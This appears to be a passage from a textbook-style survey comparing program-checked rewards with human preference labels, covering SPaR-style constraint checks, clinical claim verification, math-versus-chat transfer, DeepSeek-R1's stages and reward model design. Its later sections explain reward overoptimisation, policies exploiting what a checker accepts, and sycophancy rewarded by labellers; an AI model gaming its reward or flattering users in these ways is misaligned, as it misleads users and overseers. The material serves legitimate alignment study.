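Automatic checks can cover code's speed as well as its correctness. *SkelDPO* (2026) runs every candidate solution 50 times and records how long it takes and whether it passes the tests. A developer can then rank two correct solutions by speed, but these checks don't measure how easily a colleague could read and maintain the faster one.

### Writing constraints

A single check on form, like the one for the goldfish poem, is easy to write, but writing thousands of different ones is hard. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write them. They wrote a small set of constraints by hand, and the model produced variations on them, along with several checking functions and test cases for each variation.

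The researchers then checked the functions and test cases against each other. They kept a function only if it ran and gave the expected result on more than half of the test cases, and a test case only if more than half of the functions handled it correctly. The model also translated each function back into an instruction, and a separate classifier removed those that contradicted the original instruction.

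The researchers then attached the constraints to real user requests and sampled answers. An answer could be used as the chosen one in a preference pair if it passed more than half of its checking functions, and as the rejected one if it passed none. They also generated new pairs from the policy's own answers during training.

The method was tested on two models from Alibaba's Qwen2 series and two from Meta's Llama 3 series. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, the largest models followed 88.0% (Qwen2-72B) and 90.4% (Llama 3 70B) of instructions under the more lenient of the benchmark's two scoring rules. On FollowBench, which also contains constraints on content and style, they improved by more than 5%. The smaller models improved by over 4% on average across the two benchmarks.

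The model writes the checking functions, but each one is fixed code from then on, so the labels are programmatic. Some requests were paired with constraints that made no sense, such as a news article of at most two words. A two-word answer would pass the check but be useless as an article. The researchers therefore had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how well the request, constraint and answer fitted together, and discarded everything below 8.

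### Support for factual claims

No simple program can check whether a biography is accurate. The usual approach is to split each text into claims, score each claim, and prefer the text with the higher average score. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes two ways to score claims without human labels. One compares each claim with a reference text. The other uses the model's confidence in the claim as the score, which requires no reference text but misses errors that the model makes confidently.

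*FLAME* (2024) uses a reference-based method. A model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people, and FActScore automatically measured how many claims in each biography a reference source supported. The ten biographies of each person formed 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair became the chosen answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) works with individual sentences. A trained annotator labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, and the policy learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen text and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

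These checks are only partly programmatic. Fixed code adds up the verdicts and forms the preference pairs, but a neural network usually decides whether the evidence supports a claim. The network can make mistakes that nobody could find by reading the code.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to show how far such a checker can be trusted. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, they used a new method, VERI-DPO, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. For each of 72 patients, the model received 30 different selections of the patient's records and wrote eight summaries of each.

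The checker was another model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on claims labelled by clinicians. It classified each claim as supported by the records, contradicted by them (the paper's "Not Supported"), or not addressed. A summary gained 1 point for each supported claim, lost 3 for each contradicted claim, and lost half a point for each unaddressed claim. It also received a small bonus for the number of claims and penalties for repetition. People never compared two summaries, but clinicians' judgements of individual claims still influenced every preference label.

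The checker was not very good at judging individual claims. In an audit, only about 29% of the claims it flagged as likely contradictions were actually contradicted, and it caught about 18% of the real contradictions. Still, only about 8% of all claims were contradicted, so a flagged claim was 3.6 times as likely as an average one to be contradicted. To reduce the noise, the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in total score and a similar number of claims. This left 1,513 pairs, in which the rejected summary had 4.8 apparent contradictions on average and the chosen one had 0.5.

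On 20 patients whose records were not used in training, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the training checker. It fell from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the training pairs. The two measurements relied on different evidence, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, one would expect a larger improvement under the training checker if the policy had partly learned what that checker tends to accept.

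Two specialists in medical text, who were not practising clinicians, also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written each one. In their 100 judgements of factual faithfulness, they preferred the trained model 56 times and the original 18 times, and the rest were ties or undecided. They also preferred its summaries overall, by 51 to 19.

The gain shrank on new data. For 1,000 later patients from the same hospital system, GPT-4o's figure fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

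DPO by itself did not improve accuracy. When the researchers trained on random pairs from the same summaries, the checker still counted about 10% of claims as contradicted. When they instead dropped the bonus for the number of claims, the penalty for repetition and the rule that both summaries should make a similar number of claims, the chosen summaries contained 1.6 fewer claims on average than the rejected ones, since saying less is an easy way to avoid errors. The resulting policy scored almost as well on the training checker, but GPT-4o found more contradictions in its summaries, and it repeated itself about five times as much.

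### From mathematics to chat, and back

Gains often carry over to tasks similar to the training task. Aggarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers are complex expressions. The models also improved on multiple-choice science questions and on problems with numerical answers, including gains of 7.5% to 17.5% on the 2024 AIME competition. The FollowBench results of Dong and colleagues suggest that gains also carry over from constraints that code can check to some that it can't.

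Ordinary conversation is a much more distant task. Lanchantin and colleagues tested it directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and online DPO, which worked better in their experiments than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. They trained one version only on mathematics problems, with Math-Verify as the checker, and another only on user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. No checker exists for these requests, so a ready-made reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. They trained three more versions on both kinds of data, either one after the other or at the same time.

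The table shows all the results. MATH500 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems, scored by accuracy. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests, with GPT-4o judging the responses. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
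| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for comparison* | 67.2 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.2 points, while training on chat raised it by 30.8. On Arena-Hard, mathematics training raised the score by 7.1 points, almost a third of the gain from chat training, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap. Lanchantin and colleagues' conclusion that there is no transfer between the two kinds of task is therefore a little too strong. However, they note that both chat benchmarks include some mathematics and code, so part of the gain may come from better answers to those questions rather than better conversation.

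Chat training made the model worse at mathematics, lowering its score on MATH500 from 47.4 to 35.0 and on AMC23 from 23.7 to 15.0. The model trained on mathematics first and chat second lost its earlier gains and ended at 33.3 on MATH500, well below its starting point. In the opposite order, the model kept most of the improvement in mathematics and did better on chat than after chat training alone.

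Training on mathematics and chat together preserved 9.9 of the 11.3 points that mathematics training had added on MATH500, and both chat scores were slightly higher than with chat training alone. A developer can therefore get both abilities, but still needs some source of judgements for the chat prompts.

The higher chat scores of the combined versions are harder to interpret. The chat-only version trained on 1,000 prompts, whereas the version that went from mathematics to chat used 100,000 WildChat samples. The researchers also chose a checkpoint from each combined run by averaging its mathematics and chat rewards on held-out prompts, so even the version that finished with mathematics was partly selected for its chat score. Either difference could account for some of the gap between 62.8 and the 70s.

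All of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, a limitation Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge, and no person judged any of the chat answers. After training on 1,000 chat prompts, the model beat a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family by 19 points on AlpacaEval but solved about half as many MATH500 problems, which is a reason for caution. Users might prefer the smaller model's answers to everyday requests, but the reward model and the judge are both language models and may both favour qualities that people don't value. The fall in mathematics scores is more reliable because a program compared those answers with known results.

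### How much the check covers, and how often the model passes

Automatic preference optimisation seems to work well only if the check covers most of what the user wants and the model passes it sometimes but not always.

For a school mathematics problem, getting the right number is nearly the whole goal. A test suite checks code only on the inputs its developer thought of. A length limit captures almost nothing of what makes a news article good, so Dong and colleagues needed a language model to filter their data. Developers can extend a check, for example by timing code or counting the claims in a summary, but they have to know in advance what it misses. For most chat prompts, nobody knows how to write a check at all.

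The second condition shows up in the results of Pang and colleagues. Training removed 59% of the model's errors on GSM8K, where it started at 55.6% correct, but only 9% on MATH, where it started at 12.5%. A model that rarely succeeds gives the program few good answers to choose from, though MATH problems are also harder in other ways, so the starting pass rate can't be the whole explanation.

A high pass rate leaves too few wrong answers to form preference pairs. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in the later rounds to try to get more wrong answers. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the sampled answers to each of those prompts were either all correct or all wrong.

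Harder problems can restore the supply for a while, provided that someone knows the answers.

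## What do human comparisons record that a program does not?

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even when nobody can write a program that checks the answers. As Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

Both goldfish poems passed the check, but a reader can prefer the first to "Goldfish go. Goldfish go. Goldfish go." without explaining why. She may dislike repetition, want an image, or feel that the second poem isn't a real attempt at the request. Her choice reflects all of these reasons, weighted by how much each mattered to her. To get the same verdict from code, a programmer would have to think of each criterion, find a way to compute it and decide how much it counts, all before seeing the poems.

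In a simple version of the Bradley–Terry model, the score of an answer is a weighted sum of its properties:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

Here f_k(A) measures how strongly answer A has property k, and w_k is the weight of that property. Suppose that, other things being equal, readers choose the more direct of two answers 73% of the time and the better formatted one 62% of the time. Directness has a weight of 1 and formatting a weight of 0.5. If one answer is direct but badly formatted and the other is well formatted but indirect, their weighted scores differ by 0.5, so about 62% of readers should choose the direct one. A developer who writes a program to score answers has to choose every f and w. With enough human comparisons, the developer can estimate the weights instead, and a neural reward model can learn the properties as well.

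The weight people give each quality also changes with the prompt and the reader. A joke may suit one conversation but not another, and two people may disagree about whether it suits the same conversation. A large set of comparisons contains evidence of both effects, even though each label records only which response won.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that people's accounts of their own choices aren't fully reliable, which could be a problem for a developer who asks people for their criteria and puts those into a program. Participants rated how much each feature had influenced their decisions, from −3 to 3, and the researchers compared these ratings with each feature's importance in a model of their actual choices. Some participants relied on very few features but reported relatively many as relevant. A program based on their stated reasons would include criteria they don't act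 on, though they might still endorse those criteria on reflection.

### Counting shared words

Summarisation was an early test of how well a program's scores match human judgement. Many researchers had trained summarisers with reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) examined 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. Earlier studies had found that it ranked whole summarisation systems well. Both findings can be true because errors on individual summaries partly cancel when averaged over many, but reinforcement learning needs a useful score for each summary.

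Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with reward models trained on people's choices. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from models that had only had supervised training, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one labellers preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward models still matched the labellers' choice on 62% of such pairs. That figure is better judged against 77%, the rate at which labellers agreed with the researchers, than against 100%.

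ROUGE probably became a worse measure of quality because it rewards resemblance to the human-written references, and the summaries had become better than those references. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

Word overlap also misses some obvious errors. Reversing the participants' roles in a summary, such as changing "he left her" to "she left him", leaves most of the words in place, so it has little effect on a count of shared words. When the researchers reversed roles in reference summaries, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

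Stiennon and colleagues also used each score to pick the best of many sampled summaries. As the number of samples grew, the summaries picked using ROUGE peaked in quality earlier, and at a substantially lower level, than those picked using the reward models. They did not train a policy on ROUGE in this comparison, so it measures only how well each score selects summaries. It is also weak evidence about an answer matcher for mathematics, where agreement with the reference is almost the whole goal.

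### Which properties predict people's choices?

A reward model can predict a choice without explaining it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the reasons for choices, or at least their correlates. They converted the two answers in each pair into numerical representations of their meaning and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these differences into a few recurring features. For each dataset it learned 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

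The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing most questions with objectively correct answers. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features scored 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for a reward model. A short list of readable features captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance. The researchers also compared the features with explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

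The table shows some of the features. LMArena is a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment talked with language models about values. HH-RLHF is an early dataset from Anthropic. The third column gives the change in win rate in percentage points. The last column gives a rough judgement, not taken from the paper, of what ordinary code could detect.

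| Property of the answer | Dataset | Change | Could code check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 | Yes |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 | Yes |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 | Roughly, with a word list |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 | Only stock phrases |
| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 | The topic, but not its relevance |
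| Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | Community Alignment | +17 | No |
| Neutral tone, no partisan language | PRISM | +9 | No |
| Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | HH-RLHF | −14 | No |
| Helps with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 | No |

Code could detect some of the strongest predictors, including the largest one in the table. A program that rewarded bullet points would agree with many of Community Alignment's annotators, but a developer would need to see the comparisons to know to give bullet points so much weight. Most of the other properties depend on meaning. To detect the same properties across several datasets, Movva and colleagues used a language model to label the answers.

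Even with an accurate detector, a developer wouldn't know how much weight to give each property, because the weights vary between datasets and sometimes change sign. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas refusal was the property that LMArena's users disliked most. Developers commonly train on a mixture of such datasets, so they may be combining contradictory preferences.

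The PRISM results show how criteria can limit one another. Annotators disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8 points), but they disliked refusals to give an opinion on a controversial topic even more (−14). A programmer who noticed only the first preference might penalise opinions and produce a model that refuses to discuss topics such as abortion.

People also disagree within a single dataset. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice and uses this to estimate separate preference weights for each person. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied the most. The average annotator strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The usual training methods fit one set of preferences to everyone, so most of this information goes unused. Adjusting only the list-versus-paragraph weight for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's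 conversations, improved predictions by at most 1.1%.

These are correlations, so a feature may predict a choice without having caused it. A comparison also can't reveal a preference about something on which the two answers don't differ. If both poems in every pair rhyme, for example, no number of labels will show whether people like rhyme. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to produce answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content.

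### When a program already has the criteria

People can still improve the weight given to each measure when a program already measures the right things. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to cross rough ground to a goal. The task reward was a program that gave credit for progress and penalised collisions, closeness to obstacles and control that made the path less smooth. People then made 350 comparisons between clips of the robot's movements and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path".

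A small neural network learned a second reward from these choices. Its inputs were quantities that code can compute, such as the distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle. The task reward and the learned reward therefore relied on similar criteria, and people probably contributed mainly to how those criteria were balanced. With the task reward alone, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of runs. When the researchers added the learned reward at a weight of 0.2, this rose to 77.5%.

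However, the comparisons alone weren't enough. When the researchers trained the human reward only on people's choices, the robot succeeded in 66.7% of runs at a weight of 0.1 and 65.0% at 0.2, no better than with the task reward alone. A choice between two whole clips doesn't determine how good each step was, so many different step-by-step rewards fit the same choices. The researchers therefore added a penalty for large scores and for scores that jump from one step to the next, which raised success to 75.0% and 81.7%. Three annotators who didn't know which policy they were watching also preferred the policies trained with the penalty. At a weight of 0.2, their average preference rate was 81.8% for these policies and 23.1% for those trained without it.

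Using people's stated reasons as extra training data helped too, but less consistently. With both the reasons and the penalty, success was 78.3% at the lower weight and 73.3% at the higher one. The evaluation covered only four test scenes, so differences of a few points may well be noise.

### DeepSeek-R1: what correct answers left out

The best-known example of training on a program's scores comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Its rewards came from two fixed rules. One checked the answer by comparing it with a known result or running code against tests, and the other checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO made the higher-scoring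 ones more probable.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it started to check and revise its own work, although no rule rewarded this directly.

But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. Neither rule penalised any of this, since a correct answer earned the full reward however the reasoning was written.

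The developers dealt with these problems in four stages, which produced the second model, R1:

1. They collected several thousand examples of readable reasoning. They took R1-Zero's correct solutions, filtered out repetitive and mixed-language text, and had DeepSeek-V3, an existing chat model, tidy the rest. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their versions to produce more, and people checked the results. The developers then fine-tuned the base model on this data.
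2. They ran reinforcement learning with the same kind of rules, plus a new reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. They fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while reward models for helpfulness and safety scored general requests during the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

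The table shows scores after each stage. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
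| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

The largest improvements on open-ended requests came in the first and last stages. The first stage, which used a few thousand edited examples, put the model 25 points above R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, and the last stage added another 25. Rule-based reinforcement learning in stage 2 added only 6 points on AlpacaEval and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 4, though it recovered most of the AIME accuracy lost in the first stage. This fits the weak transfer from mathematics to chat that Lanchantin and colleagues found.

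The R1 paper describes no human comparisons in the model's training for helpfulness, so R1 does not prove that a model needs them. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times each, with the order of the answers randomised. The safety reward model was trained on single answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. People contributed mainly by rewriting and checking text, and by deciding what readable reasoning should look like. DeepSeek-V3 had itself been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some human preferences may have reached R1 indirectly.

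Part of the gain in the stage 4 scores may reflect what language-model judges score highly, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format and Arena-Hard itself uses a language model as the judge. Human votes support the quality of the finished model, since R1 shared first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) in January 2025, but they don't show which stage was responsible.

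A program can detect mixed languages by counting words in the wrong language, and the stage 2 reward included such a check. The original rules did not, and the developers added it after seeing R1-Zero's output. In a separate test on a smaller model, language consistency kept falling without this reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed with the reward and accuracy on code fell slightly, so a developer who considered only the test scores would have had no reason to add it. Poor writing is a different kind of omission because nobody has a comparable formula for good writing, and the developers name writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

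The repairs may also have lowered accuracy on some tests. R1 scored 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4 points below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the lower scores to readability alone.

### What else gets into the labels

Human comparisons also record things that developers would rather leave out, including noise. Lambert shows two answers with almost identical content that ChatGPT once offered him for comparison. Choosing either one would have been recorded as a preference.

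Other errors all point in the same direction, so they don't average out. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between their feedback-trained and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters. Length is partly a legitimate criterion, since a longer summary can cover more. Even with length controlled for, labellers preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time. But the reward model exaggerated the labellers' preference for length. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

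Lambert lists other biases, including judging an answer by its opening words and preferring certain kinds of formatting. People also reward flattery, such as agreement with their stated views at the expense of the truth. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct. Flattery is harder because it reflects something in the labellers themselves that their instructions often don't cover. One open question is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also compare the answers, since that is the person the model can flatter.

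The labels also depend on who the labellers are. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers liked summaries that copied heavily from the text, and the researchers thought the resulting model was fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and monitoring agreement. That work partly explains their 77% agreement rate, which shows that the labellers had learned to apply the researchers' standard, though most readers may not share it.

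LMArena has the opposite problem, because anyone can vote there without training. Movva and colleagues found that its users tended to vote against refusals even when the request was harmful and the other answer was unsafe. A reward model trained on these votes picked the better answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, accuracy rose to 46.2% with no clear loss on other tests. They had to judge for themselves that the voters were wrong, because they couldn't have learned this from the votes alone.

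A label can also be right for its own prompt but lead a reward model to score answers to other prompts wrongly. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disliked answers that emphasised sustainability, even though about three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the annotators probably disliked these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels could instead learn to penalise the subject in general, including in answers to a question about solar panels.

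### When the program is the better judge

When a task has a known answer and only the answer matters, a program is usually a better judge than a person. Even before the repairs, R1-Zero scored higher on AIME than the average human competitor. A typical labeller couldn't solve many AIME problems and would have to judge a solution by how careful or confident it looked. An answer matcher doesn't reward length or flattery, and it can check millions of answers.

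This advantage disappears when the result can't be checked in that way. DeepSeek's developers left mathematical proofs out of their training data, as did Lanchantin and colleagues. A labeller without expertise doesn't solve this problem either, so a developer needs an expert, a formal proof checker or a different task.

A program is also preferable when people's immediate reactions conflict with a standard that the developer has good reason to enforce. Guo and colleagues made R1 reason in the first person because users tend to find that more engaging, but acknowledge that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. In a comparison, the engagement would count in the answer's favour, but the result wouldn't show whether the trust was justified. For a question with a known answer, a program can at least check whether the model was right.

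Many requests need both automatic checks and human comparisons. For a coding task, a test suite can reject programs that fail, and people can then compare the clarity of those that pass. If people compared the programs first, they would waste time on programs that fail and could choose an elegant but broken one.

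## What does a trained reward model do, and when can it be left out?

A test suite can run on every program a policy writes, but people can compare only a small share of the programs that pass, because reinforcement learning produces them too quickly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained a model to fix software faults. Each batch contained 1,024 attempts, 64 for each of 16 problems, and tests scored them all without human annotation. At one minute per attempt, a person would need 17 hours to review one batch and about ten years of full-time work to review a thousand.

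People judge thousands of answers, and a network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then uses its predictions for all the answers that nobody reads, as in the last stage of InstructGPT's training.

A program that can already score every answer doesn't need a reward model, so an automatic pipeline loses something by leaving one out only where the model would have carried human judgement. For a calculation, almost nothing is lost, but a reward model trained on readers' choices could rank the goldfish poems that the letter-g check treats as equal. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between mathematics and code, which have checkable results, and general requests, which still depend on learned rewards.

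### How developers build one

Most reward models start as language models. At each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace the final layer with a scoring head, which turns the hidden state into a single number, the score. They join the prompt and the answer into one text, run the network over it, and take the score at the last token, where the hidden state can reflect the whole text. The simplest head is a weighted sum, r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the hidden state at the last token, and w is a list of learned weights.

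Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as InstructGPT. Suppose a reader prefers the poem that begins "Gold turns slowly" to the one that begins "Goldfish go", and the new head scores them 0.2 and 0.5. The network gives the reader's choice a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. The update raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores reach 1.4 and −0.6, the probability is 88%, the loss is 0.13, and the pair has little further influence. These updates also change the scores of similar poems, so the network can score poems that no reader has seen.

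Developers can train the whole network or only the head. Wang and colleagues froze the language model, computed each answer's hidden state once in advance, and trained only the head, which takes much less compute.

Wang and colleagues designed their head to represent disagreement. Annotators of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset agreed only about 63% of the time, and a single score can't show whether readers found an answer mediocre or were split between loving and hating it. The new head starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, so repeated runs on the same answer give a spread of scores. The scores were more likely to form separate clusters when an answer divided annotators more. A developer can train on the average, or on a lower value when the scores are widely spread. With the same data and language model, the new head matched or beat two more conventional heads trained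 for comparison.

### Learning from a program instead of from people

The comparisons could also come from a program. A developer could run the letter-g check on thousands of poems, pair passing poems with failing ones, and train a reward model on the pairs. The model would only approximate a check that takes a few lines of code. It might still be useful because it could score a poem that nearly passes above one that is far from passing. But its training labels wouldn't reflect which poems readers like, and "Goldfish go" would score well because it resembles a poem that passes.

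Such an approximation can be worthwhile when the check takes a lot of time or effort. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that scores a coding agent's work without running any tests. Tests take effort to collect, and they can't distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail, whereas a reward model can rank them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with this model solved 3 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, than one trained on test results alone. But SWE-bench Verified uses tests to decide whether a fault is fixed, so the gain shows that a finer signal helped the agent pass tests, not that programmers liked the code better.

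*SWE-RM* also warns that a reward model that is good at picking the best of several finished attempts may not be good for training. Picking requires only that the best attempt get the highest score, while training also depends on the scores of the others.

A reward model can also apply what it learned from program-checked answers to tasks that no program can check. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model on problems with verifiable answers, then used it as a judge. They report better results than with ordinary reward models or rule-based checks, including on instruction-following tasks without a verifiable answer. The verifiable problems probably taught the judge to reason more carefully. Its standard for a good reply to an open-ended request must have come mostly from the original language model, which had learned from human writing and possibly from human preferences.

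Adding a reward model to an automatic pipeline doesn't by itself add human feedback. A reward model trained on the program's labels adds coverage, speed or a finer scale.

### The implicit reward in a DPO-trained policy

DPO trains no separate reward model, but a DPO-trained policy can still score answers. The score, called the policy's implicit reward, is the term β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the DPO loss. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the chosen poem had a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3, so their implicit rewards are 1 and −1.5. A developer could use these scores to label new pairs, which might seem to make a separate reward model unnecessary.

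Early evidence suggested that a separate reward model still has an advantage. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, one dataset at a time, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then measured how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two did about equally well, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time, and the implicit one was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

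The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues first ran DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, then used each reward to label the model's new answers for two further rounds. The table shows the model's percentage win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the new labels | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
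| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

The new rounds used different prompts, and the answers changed as the model did, so labelling them required the kind of extrapolation that the implicit reward handled less well.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause, which is puzzling because the two rewards can share the same data, loss and language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Their theory and experiments suggest that implicit rewards rely more heavily on superficial token-level cues. This is plausible because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward adds up how much more likely each token has become. Two answers with the same meaning but different words can therefore get quite different totals. An explicit head scores the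 hidden state, which can represent the meaning of both answers similarly.

For DPO on human pairs, this is a reason to train a separate reward model if the developer wants to label many new answers. It matters less for automatic preference optimisation, because the implicit reward there approximates the program's verdicts, and the program can still check new answers directly.

### How a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates

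A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor target for training, because training changes which answers it has to score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example with three possible answers. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the initial model writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has this feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

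The reward looks fine on the initial model's answers because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the overrated one rarely appears. The formula for the best policy shows what happens as the penalty β shrinks and training moves further from the initial model.

| Penalty β | Share of answer 1 | Share of answer 2 | Share of answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
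| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table. Acceptability rises at first, as the policy drops the second answer, and then falls as the third becomes dominant. Liu and colleagues say that in language models, answers of this third kind can be repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

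Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real networks. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold model's scores.

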